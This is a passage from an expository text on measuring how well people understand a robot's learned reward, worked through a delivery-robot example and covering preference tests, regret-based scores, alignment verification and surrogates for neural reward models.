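The belief that the robot prefers route C is correct without the bonus and wrong with it. The robot makes the same trips from each depot either way and never chooses between depots, so neither answer describes its behaviour. For this reason, Muslimani and colleagues used a fixed starting square when they sampled their trajectories.

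Short clips cause a similar problem because they can end in different places. Two clips might start at the same point, with the robot driving two dry metres towards the goal in one and two dry metres away from it in the other. Without the progress bonus, both clips have a return of −2, so they tie, but with the bonus their returns are 8 and −12.

Most people would say that the robot prefers the first clip even without the bonus, since the second leaves it further from the goal. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) uses a delivery game, with rewards shown as dollar amounts, to compare two accounts of how people judge short clips. In one, they judge by summed reward, and in the other by regret, which is the return lost compared with the best available behaviour. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that training people in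 one of these accounts moves their answers towards it, and that rewording the question also does so in some settings. A researcher who uses clips therefore has to choose an account and explain it to participants. Both accounts rank complete trips in the same order if the trips share a start and no outcomes are random.

### Recovering the strength of a preference

Cara gets a perfect score on A, B and C although she values a recharge stop three times as much as the robot does. Under the robot's reward, C is better than A by 1 and A is better than B by 2. Under Cara's, C is better than A by 5 and A is better than B by 1. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) point out in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* that a comparison between two behaviours carries a single bit of information. It doesn't show how much better one of them is, or whether either is good.

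Choices between lotteries can recover the missing preference strengths, up to scaling and shaping. The researcher could ask whether the robot would rather take route A or an unfamiliar road that turns out like C with probability p and like B otherwise. The robot prefers the unfamiliar road when p is above 2/3. Ana's weights give the same threshold, Cara's give a threshold of 1/6, and Ben's favor the unfamiliar road at any p.

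A single question with p = 1/2 is therefore enough to reveal Cara's mistake. To measure the mistake, the researcher can halve the remaining range of p with each question. Someone who knows the robot's reward would choose A at 1/2, the road at 3/4, A at 5/8 and the road at 11/16. After these four answers, the switching point must lie between 0.625 and 0.6875. The switching point equals the gap between A and B divided by the gap between C and B, and neither scaling nor shaping changes it.

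If the researcher only wants to know whether a belief is close enough, two gambles suffice. The robot should reject the road at p = 0.6 and accept it at p = 0.75, and anyone who predicts both choices must place A's return between 60% and 75% of the way from B's to C's. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) similarly uses gambles between the best and worst states to test a robot's reward. It proves that two queries are enough to verify the reward to a chosen accuracy, even for environments with different dynamics. But each query requires the robot's entire policy in a specially designed environment, so a person would have to answer separate questions about each state.

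The coefficient can include gambles, since Muslimani and colleagues define it for trajectory distributions. Their example of a self-driving car shows why this is useful. The car's reward gives a return of 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A person would put these outcomes in the same order, so the coefficient is 1. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. With the gamble included, five of the six pairs agree, and the coefficient falls to (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

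That example also hints at a problem with using gambles to test beliefs. Participants who dislike risk may assume that the robot does too, so the researcher should tell them that it judges gambles by their average return, unless the test is partly meant to find out whether they know this.

### The pairs are part of the reference

The delivery robot now gets a fourth option, route D, which is 14 metres long, has no mud and includes one recharge stop. Its features are (14, 0, 1) and its return is −14 + 2 = −12, so the robot prefers route A, at −10. Ana agrees. Ben's weights give D a return of −12.8 and A a return of −10, so he is right as well. Cara's weights give D a return of −8, so she wrongly expects the robot to travel four extra metres to recharge.

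| Pairs in the test | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs of A, B and C | 1 | −0.33 | 1 |
| A and D only | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| All pairs of A, B, C and D | 1 | 0.18 | 0.55 |

The observers' beliefs and the robot's reward are the same in every row, but each pair tests one trade-off. Comparing A with C tests whether a recharge stop is worth one extra metre, and all three observers know that it is. Comparing A with D tests whether it is worth four extra metres. A score of 1 therefore means little unless the researcher reports which pairs it came from.

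The last row also contains a tie, because B and D both have a return of −12. Ana ties them too, so the pair does not count toward her score. Ben and Cara each prefer one of the two, which adds 1 to X₀, and Cara's score becomes (4 − 1)/√(6 × 5) = 0.55. If the researcher had forced everyone to pick a route, even a person with perfect knowledge would have scored only 5/√30 = 0.91, so a forced-choice test should leave out exact ties.

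How the researcher combines the rewards can also change the correct answer. Ma and colleagues use the average reward per step, because their clips differ in length and the race resembles a task that never ends. If each metre counts as one step, the average is −1 for route A and −0.86 for D, and Cara would be right. But a delivery trip ends, and the robot plans for the highest total, so the total is the right reference here.

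### Choosing the pairs

Choosing pairs at random is easy to defend, but the quality of the questions depends on the pool of trajectories. If many of the trajectories are absurd, most questions are easy. For example, adding a dry 30-metre detour to routes A, B and C raises Ben's score from −0.33 to 0.33, because he knows that the robot would avoid the detour.

A pool can also be too narrow. Muslimani and colleagues recommend trajectories that differ in kind, and they drew 12 from partly trained agents, four each with low, medium and high returns. To check whether 12 were enough, they scored 54 reward functions on many such sets and compared the results with scores from 1,200 trajectories. The average rank correlation was 0.83 with 12 trajectories, 0.93 with 25 and 0.98 with 100. This suggests that a small, varied set is good for telling which of two people understands the robot better, though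 not that either person's score would stay the same on a larger set.

More complicated tasks may need more pairs. In Ma and colleagues' racing system, a language model wrote candidate rewards and the coefficient filtered them before training. The coefficient needed about 100 comparisons to predict, comfortably better than guessing, which rewards would produce the preferred drivers, but each run of the system had collected at most 40.

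Sanneman and Shah choose their questions for maximum information gain instead. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) describes this method for robots that learn from people. The information gain of a question is

(uncertainty about the answer) − (average uncertainty that would remain if the person's weights were known).

The best questions are easy for the person to answer but have answers the robot can't predict. In a test of beliefs, the researcher takes the robot's place and tries to find out which weights the participant has in mind. Suppose the candidates are Ana's, Ben's and Cara's weights, and people answer without error. Asking participants to compare A with C is useless because all three sets of weights lead to the same answer. Comparing A with B singles out Ben's weights, and comparing A with D singles out Cara's, so these two questions are enough to identify the belief.

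Informative pairs are good for diagnosis but give a poor estimate of how often someone would predict the robot correctly in daily use, because they leave out the questions that everyone gets right. If the researcher also adapts each question to earlier answers, participants will see different pairs, so their shares of correct answers won't be comparable. Participants may also infer something about the reward from the choice of pairs. Habibian and colleagues start from the idea that a robot's questions reveal what it has learned, and a test full of recharge stops might likewise suggest that recharging matters. It helps to tell participants that the researcher picked the pairs, and to withhold feedback until the end.

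Near-tied pairs test fine distinctions, but a mistake on one matters little, and a tiny change in the robot's weights can change the correct answer. If the weight for mud moved from −3 to −3.01, the robot would prefer D to B instead of being indifferent. People's answers are also less reliable on these pairs because, as Muslimani and colleagues note in the 2026 paper, an evaluator may struggle to tell very similar trajectories apart. Yet the coefficient counts such a pair as heavily as one where the returns differ by 100. If the aim is to find serious misunderstandings, the two errors should not count equally, so the main test can sensibly require a minimum difference between the returns.

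If the aim of that test is to measure how well someone will predict the robot at work, the best pairs are sampled from the choices the robot is likely to face, in proportion to how often they occur. Cara will often be wrong on streets where the alternatives resemble A and D, but never on streets like the original one. Rare but dangerous choices would hardly appear in such a sample, so they need a separate set with its own score. To keep scores comparable, the researcher fixes both sets before anyone takes the test and gives everyone the same pairs.

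### Correcting for guesses

A person who guesses between two trajectories is right half the time, so a raw score of 50% shows no knowledge of the robot. The coefficient already allows for this. Ma and colleagues write the version without ties as (2P − N)/N, where N is the number of pairs, and a reward that produces random values scores about zero. If participants pick the best of k trajectories, as in Sanneman and Shah's test, the equivalent correction is

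(share correct − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

With two trajectories, this score is the same as the coefficient. With four, someone who gets 50% right scores 0.33, because guessing would get 25% right.

The correction works on average, but a short test can still mislead. Someone who tosses a coin for each of the three pairs of A, B and C has a one-in-eight chance of a perfect score. Ben's −0.33 is no evidence of a systematic mistake either, since someone guessing would score that low or lower half the time. With 20 separate pairs, a guesser has only a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right. This calculation holds only if the pairs are separate. Twelve trajectories make 66 pairs, but ranking the 12 is not the same as answering 66 independent questions.

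But people who don't know the reward are more likely to follow a simple rule than to guess at random. The rule "it takes the shorter route" gives the wrong answer for every pair among A, B and C but the right one for A and D. "It goes wherever it can recharge" is right about A and C and about B and C, but wrong about A and D. A researcher can score a few such rules before the study begins and add pairs until none of them scores well.

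## What happens when the score compares behaviour?

People who live or work near a robot mostly need to know what it will do next. A researcher can test this directly by showing participants a new environment and asking them to draw the robot's route or pick it from a few options. Ana, Ben and Cara would each plan a route using the weights they think the robot has. Among the three original routes, Ana and Cara predict route C, and Ben predicts route B.

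### Ties between routes

The strictest way to mark a prediction is to check whether it matches the robot's own trajectory exactly. Suppose the town also has a route E, which passes the park on the other side from route C but has the same totals of 11 metres, no mud and one recharge stop. Both routes have a return of −9, and the robot takes C only because its planner lists C first. Ana knows the exact proportions of the weights, but she can't work out from them which of the two routes the robot will take.

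| Predicted route | Return | Exact match | Member of the optimal set | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | −9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E | −9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A | −10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | −12 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Ties like this are common in gridworlds. A robot that has to move three squares right and two squares up over uniform ground has ten equally short paths. Someone who knows its reward and picks one of these paths at random would match the robot's path only 10% of the time.

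The researcher can avoid this by accepting any trajectory with the highest return. The mark is still all-or-nothing, so predicting A carries the same penalty as predicting B. Regret, the return lost by not taking the best route, gives the two predictions different scores.

Ties in a person's belief cause the opposite problem. Someone who thinks the weights are (−1, −3, +1) gives A and C the same return of −10. If they answer C, they get full marks by luck. Asking participants to mark every route the robot might take would reveal the mistake.

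### Putting regret on a scale

Regret is in the units of the reward, so doubling the robot's weights would double Ben's regret from 3 to 6. To get a score without units, Sanneman and Shah ask people to demonstrate the best behaviour by the robot's reward and calculate

1 − (R(ξ*) − R(ξ_H)) / R(ξ*),

where ξ* is the optimal trajectory and ξ_H is the person's. This "best demonstration" score simplifies to R(ξ_H)/R(ξ*), the ratio of the two returns.

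When returns are negative, the ratio gives worse routes higher scores. Ben's route B scores 1 − 3/(−9) = 1.33, route A scores 1.11, and the correct route C scores 1. With the progress bonus, which adds 30 to every route, B scores 18/21 = 0.86. If a different bonus added 9 to every route, the optimal return would be zero and the ratio would be undefined.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora list the same ratio among the standard measures for reward learning. They note that it has to be inverted when returns are negative, and that returns of mixed sign need some other normalisation. Inverting it gives Ben 9/12 = 0.75, which is below 1, but the bonus still changes his score to 0.86.

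Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, use a better version, which they credit to Sanneman and Shah (2023), in *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming*. It divides the regret by the difference between the best and worst returns:

1 − (R(ξ*) − R(ξ_H)) / (R(ξ*) − R(ξ⁻)).

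Here ξ⁻ is the worst possible trajectory. The range is 3 with or without the progress bonus, so B scores 0 and A scores 0.67 in both cases. Doubling the weights doubles both the regret and the range, so the score stays the same. Skalse and colleagues scale regret by the range for the same reason. The two versions can give such different numbers that readers need to know which one a study used before comparing its scores with another's.

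The formula uses the return of the worst trajectory. A robot that can drive in circles forever has no worst return, so the formula works only for tasks of limited length. Even then, the worst trajectory may be absurd. Adding the dry 30-metre detour, for example, raises Ben's score from 0 to 0.86, although he makes the same mistake.

A researcher could instead replace the worst return with the average return of a route chosen at random, so that choosing at random scores zero on average. With the three original routes, A would score 0.25 and B would score −1.25. This version is also unaffected by scaling and shaping, but the detour would still raise Ben's score, to 0.52. Either way, the researcher should calculate the baseline from routes that someone might seriously expect the robot to take.

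### What studies have asked people to predict

In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) taught people the driving style of a simulated car. The car's reward had five features, including closeness to another car and distance from the goal. Participants watched the car drive optimally in one or more traffic situations. Then, in each of six new situations, they picked which of four trajectories best matched the car's style and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Their score for each answer was the confidence rating if they were right and minus that rating if they were wrong.

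Someone who guesses among four options with confidence c scores −c/2 on average, so a score of zero does not mean guessing. The formula also gives people little reason to report moderate confidence, because a participant who wanted the highest score would report 7 whenever they thought they were more likely to be right than wrong, and 1 otherwise.

Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people and kept the 161 who passed an attention check. They compared several ways of choosing the examples. For a learner who reasons perfectly, a single example was enough to rule out every other set of weights they considered. The participants did significantly better with examples chosen for a learner who can't distinguish trajectories that look alike. The number of examples had almost no correlation with performance (0.03).

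In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) asked 216 people to produce the robot's paths themselves. One of their three simulated tasks is close to the delivery example, with weights in the proportions −1 per action, −3 for mud and +3.5 for recharging. Participants knew which features mattered but not their weights, and the tasks showed things like mud as abstract shapes so that participants could not rely on what they already knew about mud. After five to seven demonstrations in each task, participants predicted the robot's path in six new environments, and any optimal path counted as correct.

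Lee and colleagues also proposed a way to estimate how hard each prediction is. They take all the weights a learner might still believe in and measure how many would produce the robot's actual path. The fewer that would, the harder the prediction.

Suppose someone knows only that the delivery robot dislikes distance and mud and likes recharging. Scale doesn't matter, so the possible trade-offs between distance and recharging correspond to angles from 0° to 90°, and Lee and colleagues treat all directions as equally likely. To predict that the robot prefers C to A, the person has to think a recharge stop is worth more than one metre to the robot, which is the case for half of the angles. To predict that it prefers A to the 14-metre route D, they have to think a stop is worth less than four metres, which is the case for 84%. A much harder test would offer the robot two optional stops, one adding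 1.9 metres to the trip and the other 2.1. The robot would make only the first stop, and the person would predict this for just 2.5% of the angles.

In the study, people found an optimal path in 86% of easy tests, 71% of medium ones and 40% of hard ones. They were also less confident on harder tests.

The difficulty of the tests affected which teaching method looked better. Lee and colleagues compared their earlier method with a new one that chose demonstrations to contradict what the learner probably expected. The new method raised the share of correct answers on hard tests from 37% to 44% but lowered it on easy tests from 90% to 83%, with no significant difference overall.

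*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) later added tests during the lessons and a running model of the learner's beliefs. Narayan adapted this curriculum in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*. In the practice tests, some of the 39 participants only predicted the robot's path, some also explained their predictions, and some first corrected a wrong path. Thirty returned for another test 24 to 36 hours later. The three groups did not differ significantly on either test, but with only 12 to 14 people in each group at the start, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

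Narayan scored each answer by whether it was optimal and also by its regret, because the first measure may be too coarse. On the delayed test, people had significantly lower regret in a taxi task than in a skateboard task, but the number of optimal answers did not differ significantly. Regret may have reflected differences between wrong answers that the other measure leaves out. But Narayan did not divide regret by the range, and the skateboard task used a larger grid, so the possible regret may simply have been larger there.

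Regret can also show that two wrong paths reflect the same mistake. In one taxi test, participants drove through the same amount of mud in two places. The paths had equal returns, and both fit the belief that the penalty for mud is smaller than the penalty for two actions.

### The best route or the route the robot takes

So far, the robot has always taken a route with the highest return. Suppose its planner saves time by ignoring every route longer than 10 metres. The learned reward is the same, but the robot now takes route A. Ana predicts C, which is the route the reward favours, so she is wrong about what the robot will do. Someone who believes that recharging is worth nothing would correctly predict A.

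In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming the robot is rational, meaning it takes only actions that are optimal under its reward. A researcher can check this assumption by scoring the robot's own routes. Under the range formula, the robot with the limited planner scores 0.67 for taking A, so its behaviour is not a reliable guide to the best route.

The right reference depends on why people need the belief. Someone who has to keep out of the robot's way needs to know where it will go. A teacher deciding whether to correct the reward needs to know which route the reward favours, because more lessons about recharging wouldn't make this planner consider longer routes.

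Regret is no longer a suitable score if the prediction is compared with what the robot does. Ana's route C has a higher return than the robot's route A, so her regret compared with the robot would be −1. The researcher could instead check whether her prediction is among the routes the robot takes in repeated runs, or measure how far apart the two routes are. Huang and colleagues used the average distance between two cars' positions at each moment to model which trajectories people would find hard to tell apart. The same formula could score a prediction, but it would give partial credit for a nearby route, even one that crossed mud the robot always avoids.

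### Knowing the reward but planning badly

A person can know the weights and still draw the wrong route. Sanneman and Shah acknowledge this, and Lee and colleagues doubt that people can easily work out the best behaviour from a list of numbers. When people found the best path in only 40% of hard tests, some may have misunderstood the reward, while others may have understood it and missed a better path. The difficulty measure can't separate these explanations because it depends only on what people believe about the weights, on the assumption that they plan correctly.

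More features probably make this worse. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) found that people reported a higher workload and understood the reward less well when it had more features. When people have to demonstrate a behaviour, some of their apparent loss of understanding could come from having to keep track of more features while planning.

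Multiple choice makes the task easier, because participants only have to recognise the best trajectory. Huang and colleagues chose it because "people can drive like themselves, but not so easily like others". They also excluded wrong options whose returns were too close to that of the best option. In each test, two options followed one strategy, such as merging ahead of another car, and two followed the opposite one. Someone who knew only which strategy the car would use could therefore guess correctly half the time, while someone who knew nothing would be right a quarter of the time.

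The options can also hide what people believe. If a participant expects a route that isn't among the four, they have to pick another one, and the researcher never learns which route they expected.

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah kept the demonstrations but ran pilot studies to make sure people could solve the tasks. In the main experiment, 51 people saw simplified maps of the rewards in a 5 × 5 grid and drew the best path they could. The researchers varied how accurately the maps showed the true rewards. People drew better paths when the maps were more accurate. The correlation between map error and score was −0.68 when the rewards were random and −0.63 when they changed smoothly across the grid.

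A second experiment, with 47 people, used colours to represent the rewards. The path score no longer correlated significantly with map error. The researchers note that these explanations were visually more complicated. Even if a pilot shows that people can solve a task, they may still make mistakes when they first have to interpret an unfamiliar explanation.

A control group would measure the problem more directly. The researcher would give some participants the exact weights and ask them to draw the best routes in the same test environments. If they succeed in 70% of the hard tests, then 70% is the practical maximum, and a score of 40% among people who had to infer the weights is much closer to it than it looks. The researcher could also list the metres, mud and recharge stops for each possible route. Participants would then have almost no planning to do, but the test would be nearly the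 same as asking which trajectory the robot prefers.

### Predicting correctly with the wrong reward

Cara, by contrast, predicts route C and gets full marks, although she greatly overestimates the value of a recharge stop. Even someone who assigns weights of (+1, +1, 0), and so believes that mud increases the robot's reward, gets full marks on these routes.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora judge estimated weights by how well the resulting behaviour scores under the true reward. They prove that a nearly perfect score in one environment gives no useful guarantee about the score in another. In one example, a mobile robot trades off path length against smoothness, and two estimates are equally far from the true weights. For one destination, the first estimate achieves 98% of the best possible score and the second achieves 92%. For another destination, the first achieves 95% and the second is optimal.

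They also compared random weights across pairs of environments in three planning tasks. The average correlation between results in the two environments was 0.44 for the mobile robot and 0.48 for a simulated car. It was 0.80 for an arm that served drinks, but even there some correlations were negative. The researcher therefore has to test people in several environments, and the number depends on the task.

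People may also predict behaviour without thinking about a reward. Huang and colleagues found that participants who had seen the car use only one of two opposite strategies tended to expect it always to use that strategy. They did worse on the other strategy than people who had seen neither. Participants' scores correlated strongly (0.83) with whether they had seen an example of the relevant strategy.

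Huang and colleagues then added examples until people had seen every strategy. With this change, their method did significantly better than showing the car in random situations (p = 0.049), but they did not correct for multiple comparisons.

Some of Narayan's participants described copying. One wrote, "I simply followed the demonstration I was given previously". Most participants who gave explanations talked mainly about costs and trade-offs, and this group generally predicted the robot better. But only two people mainly copied, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well copying works.

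To catch these shortcuts, the researcher needs environments where different beliefs lead to different predictions. For example, a choice between A and D would expose Cara. In each of three kinds of traffic, Huang and colleagues included one test for each of the two strategies, so nobody could do well by always expecting the car to merge in front. An empty road would have been a poor test, because cautious and aggressive cars would both drive straight ahead.

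### Which questions are enough

Brown and colleagues study which questions can establish that a robot shares a person's values. Their theory also applies to testing a person, with the robot's learned reward as the standard. Suppose the person's belief leads to a policy π′. It is ε-value aligned if, from every state s,

V*(s) − V^π′(s) ≤ ε,

where V*(s) is the best expected return from that state by the learned reward, and V^π′(s) is the expected return of the person's policy by the same reward. In other words, the regret is never more than ε, wherever the robot starts. Alignment is exact if ε is zero.

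If the person plans perfectly, their belief is exactly aligned when every policy that is optimal under the belief is also optimal under the robot's reward. The belief (−1, −3, +1) fails because it makes route A optimal as well as C, so an observer with this belief might sometimes answer A, which is wrong, instead of C.

For linear rewards, Brown and colleagues turn this into a set of inequalities. The believed weights w′ pass if

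w′ · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) > 0

for every state s, every optimal action a and every worse action b. The inequalities resemble those for a behavioural equivalence class, with μ again listing expected feature totals, but they are strict, which excludes ties and the belief that every weight is zero.

The robot's choice among routes A, B and C gives two inequalities. A second street, where the robot can choose only between A and D, gives a third. The table shows the left-hand side of each inequality for the observers' weights.

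| Condition | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| C is better than A: w₁ + w₃ > 0 | 2 | 0.2 | 5 |
| C is better than B: 5w₁ − 2w₂ + w₃ > 0 | 6 | −0.6 | 6 |
| A is better than D: −4w₁ − w₃ > 0 | 4 | 2.8 | −2 |

Ben fails on the first street and Cara on the second. Only Ana meets all three conditions, so she will predict the robot's choice on both streets if she plans correctly. In a larger problem, many inequalities follow from others, and the researcher can use linear programming to remove them.

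Brown and colleagues prove that several kinds of question can establish exact alignment, including those about weights, the rewards of enough states, and preferences between trajectories. In a small island world with a goal, plain ground and water, two preference questions were enough. One checked that the agent would rather go to the goal than wander over more ground, and the other that it would rather cross ground than water.

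Asking only what the agent would do in each state cannot establish exact alignment, because the agent might choose a correct action from a tie and could choose differently next time. When researchers ask someone to draw a single route, they get a series of such actions, so even a perfect score doesn't rule out a tie.

Tests based on actions can still be accurate in practice. Brown and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the states to ask about. The most accurate method asked about states along the trajectories that would best teach the reward, and it made almost no errors in random gridworlds. Asking about states where the best action was much better than the average one took more questions, many of them redundant. Asking about one state for each necessary inequality took the fewest questions but let more misaligned agents pass.

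These results assume a test-taker who plans perfectly and answers consistently. People do neither, so the researcher must allow for mistakes. Brown and colleagues' general definition of a test limits how often a misaligned agent may pass and an aligned one may fail. They also suggest using only pairs whose returns differ by at least ε, so that nobody fails over a trivial difference.

For example, the researcher could test each of the three conditions in the table with two pairs of routes, which makes six questions. If participants have to answer all six correctly, someone who guesses has a 2% chance of passing, but someone who understands the robot and gets one answer in ten wrong by accident has only a 53% chance. If five correct answers are enough, the guesser's chance rises to 11% and the other person's to 89%.

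## What is the reference when the reward is a neural network without named features?

So far, the delivery robot has had three weights that a researcher can read. But many learned rewards are neural networks that take in a camera image, or a list of positions and joint angles, and output a number. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) used reward networks with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, which have thousands of parameters. These parameters are facts about the robot, but none of them stands for mud or distance, so nothing a person could say would match one of them.

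Different parameters can also compute the same function. If two units in a layer swap places and keep their connections, every output stays the same. In networks of this kind, the same is true if we double a unit's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights.

The function the network computes can still serve as the reference, but a question such as "does it care about mud?" has no answer until "care" is defined. It could mean that a simple formula containing mud fits the network's outputs, that the output changes when someone adds mud to the scene, that the robot avoids mud, or that its trainers rewarded it for avoiding mud. The same network can meet some of these definitions and fail others.

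A reward network cannot tell some inputs apart. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) studies language reward models, which score a language model's answers. These models turn each answer into a list of numbers, called a representation, and compute the score from that list, so two answers with the same representation get the same score. If a delivery robot's vision system represented mud and wet tarmac identically, its reward could not penalise one without penalising the other.

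### Fitting a simple reward to the network

Sanneman and Shah designed their tests for linear rewards. They note that explaining a reward directly may be infeasible if people can't interpret its features, and they plan to define a set of human concepts in advance and find each concept's weight by regression. They intend the fitted formula, called a surrogate, as an explanation, but it can also serve as the reference for a test.

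The researcher chooses the concepts and a set of trajectories, computes the network's return for each trajectory, and finds the concept weights that best predict those returns. People's beliefs can then be scored against the weights of this surrogate as if the robot had a linear reward. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) argues that a surrogate should be as simple as possible, because it represents the calculation people have to do in their heads.

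The agreement between a surrogate and the network is called fidelity. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measures it as the share of the variance in the network's outputs that the surrogate explains:

fidelity = 1 − (mean squared difference between network and surrogate) / (variance of the network's outputs).

Suppose the delivery robot's reward is now a network that happens to give every trip the same return as before. The researcher doesn't know this and chooses two concepts, metres travelled and metres of mud. There are eight routes, one for each combination of 8 or 11.2 metres of travel, 0 or 0.8 metres of mud, and a recharge stop or none. The best fit is

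return ≈ 1 − metres travelled − 3 × metres of mud.

The network adds 2 for a recharge stop, so the surrogate is 1 too low for routes with a stop and 1 too high for the others. The mean squared difference is 1 and the variance of the returns is 5, so the surrogate explains 80% of the variance. Its weights, (−1, −3, 0), are the ones the teacher intended.

The table compares the eight routes' returns under each person's weights with the returns under the surrogate and under the network. One of these people is a teacher who assumes the robot learned the intended weights.

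| | Correlation with the surrogate | Correlation with the network | Predicted choice among A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.00 | 0.89 | A |
| Ana | 0.89 | 1.00 | C |
| Ben | 0.91 | 0.96 | B |
| Cara | 0.53 | 0.85 | C |

The teacher matches the surrogate perfectly but predicts route A, and the robot takes route C. Ana loses marks for noticing the 20% that the surrogate leaves out, and she ranks below even Ben, who values recharging less. Under Sanneman and Shah's intersection over union, the teacher would score 1.0 and Ana 0.5, because her list includes recharge stops and the two comparisons involving them, which the surrogate's list lacks.

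The surrogate also can't distinguish Ana from someone who has recharging backwards. A person who believes the weights are (−1, −3, −2) has the same correlation of 0.89 with the surrogate, but only 0.60 with the network. In general, if a belief has a correlation of r with a least-squares surrogate of fidelity F, its correlation with the network on the same routes lies between

r√F − √((1 − r²)(1 − F)) and r√F + √((1 − r²)(1 − F)).

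For Ana's surrogate score, this range runs from 0.60 to 1.00.

Fidelity also depends on the trajectories. On routes A, B and C, the same surrogate explains only 36% of the variance. Eshbaugh found a similar drop for a network that predicted Californian house prices. A linear surrogate had a fidelity of about 0.65 in the middle 80% of the income range and 0.29 in the lowest 10%. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes fidelity on a finite set of points from exact agreement over the whole domain. A high score on eight routes establishes only the first, so the surrogate may still disagree with the network on a ninth.

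Even a small unexplained part can matter. In another of Eshbaugh's tests, a surrogate had a fidelity of 0.92 to a network that predicted medical costs. The network explained 87% of the variance in the real costs, but the surrogate explained only 67%. A linear model fitted directly to the costs explained 78%.

A study that uses a surrogate should therefore report the surrogate's concepts, the trajectories used to fit it, and its fidelity on the test trajectories. Researchers should also give the surrogate the participants' test and score it against the network's answers. For the teacher, the study could report "matched a surrogate that explains 80% of the variance over eight routes but predicts the wrong route among A, B and C". If participants mention something outside the surrogate's concepts, as Ana does, researchers should leave that part unscored until someone has checked it against the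 network.

Surrogates for a robot's policy need the same care. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) defines fidelity as the share of states in which the surrogate and the original policy choose the same action. Its study of 30 people used only a surrogate, a decision tree for the video game Ms. Pac-Man. *ReShap* (2026) also based the four questions in its human study on a decision tree. Such questions can show whether people follow the tree, but they show whether people understand the original policy only if the tree and the policy agree on those particular questions.

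### Looking for a more readable reward

A surrogate is usually not equivalent to the network. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, instead search among rewards that differ from the learned one only by potential shaping. They add a shaping term to the network's output and adjust its potential by gradient descent to make the result as easy to read as possible. In one version they look for rewards close to zero on most steps, and in another for rewards that change little from one step to the next. Canonicalisation also picks one reward from a class, but not for readability.

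In small gridworlds, this method turned heavily shaped rewards back into something close to a single reward at the goal, but rewards learned from comparisons or demonstrations stayed noisy. Because the method could clean up shaped versions of the true reward, Jenner and Gleave concluded that the remaining noise probably reflected real errors in what the networks had learned. A researcher could use the cleaned-up reward as a reference without losing any of these errors, but it is still a map of rewards, so someone has to decide which statements about mud or distance it supports.

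Researchers have looked for concepts inside language reward models. One tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the reward model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set, in the hope that each feature has a recognisable meaning. *SAFER* (2025) uses one to find safety-related features in a trained reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) rebuilds the reward model to compute the reward directly from such features, which shows how much each one contributed. These features can serve as the reference for the rebuilt model, but not for the original.

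The names given to features are still interpretations. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026), one feature responds to mathematical terms such as "matrix" and "theta" and is easy to name. Another responds to words such as "think" and "remember" but also to common function words. The paper does not claim that either feature causes the reasoning associated with it.

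Researchers could apply the technique to a robot's reward network, since it needs only the network's internal activity. Naming the features would probably be harder than in a language model, where a researcher can read the words that activate a feature most strongly. A robotics researcher would have to work out what moments from different trajectories have in common. Any name is a hypothesis until someone changes the thing it refers to and checks whether the reward changes.

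### Changing one concept in the input

The researcher builds a reference from such changes by editing a trajectory so that only one concept differs and recording how the return changes. For example, drying out the two metres of mud on route B raises its return from −12 to −6. An observer who says this would help as much as shortening the route by six metres is right, whatever the scale of the network's outputs.

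Comparing existing muddy and dry trips would suggest a penalty of 1.25 per metre of mud instead of 3. Route B, the muddy one, is also the shortest, so its return is only 2.5 below the average of A and C. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in language reward models. If negative reviews in a dataset contain more typos, a model that penalises only typos will seem to penalise negativity. *RATE* therefore defines the influence of an attribute as its average treatment effect, the average change in reward when the attribute changes and everything else stays the same.

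Edits rarely change only one feature. Reber and colleagues had a language model rewrite each text to change one attribute, and it often corrected typos as well. To cancel out such side effects, they had the model rewrite the text again to restore the attribute, then compared the two rewrites. Suppose an image editor removes the mud from route B but also brightens every picture, which adds 0.5 to the network's return. The return rises from −12 to −5.5, so the mud seems to lower it by 6.5. If the editor then puts the mud back, the return is −11.5, and the difference between the two edited trips is the correct 6. This works if the side effects are the same in both directions and don't interact with the effect of mud.

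Roboticists can often change the scene itself. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) used such changes to train robots. When people corrected only the arm's movements, all the models learned to respond to the area where the laptop and a cup had started out, rather than to the laptop itself. When people moved the laptop away, one of the models learned roughly the right feature. Moving the laptop could also test a trained network, by showing whether the penalty follows the laptop or stays in the original area.

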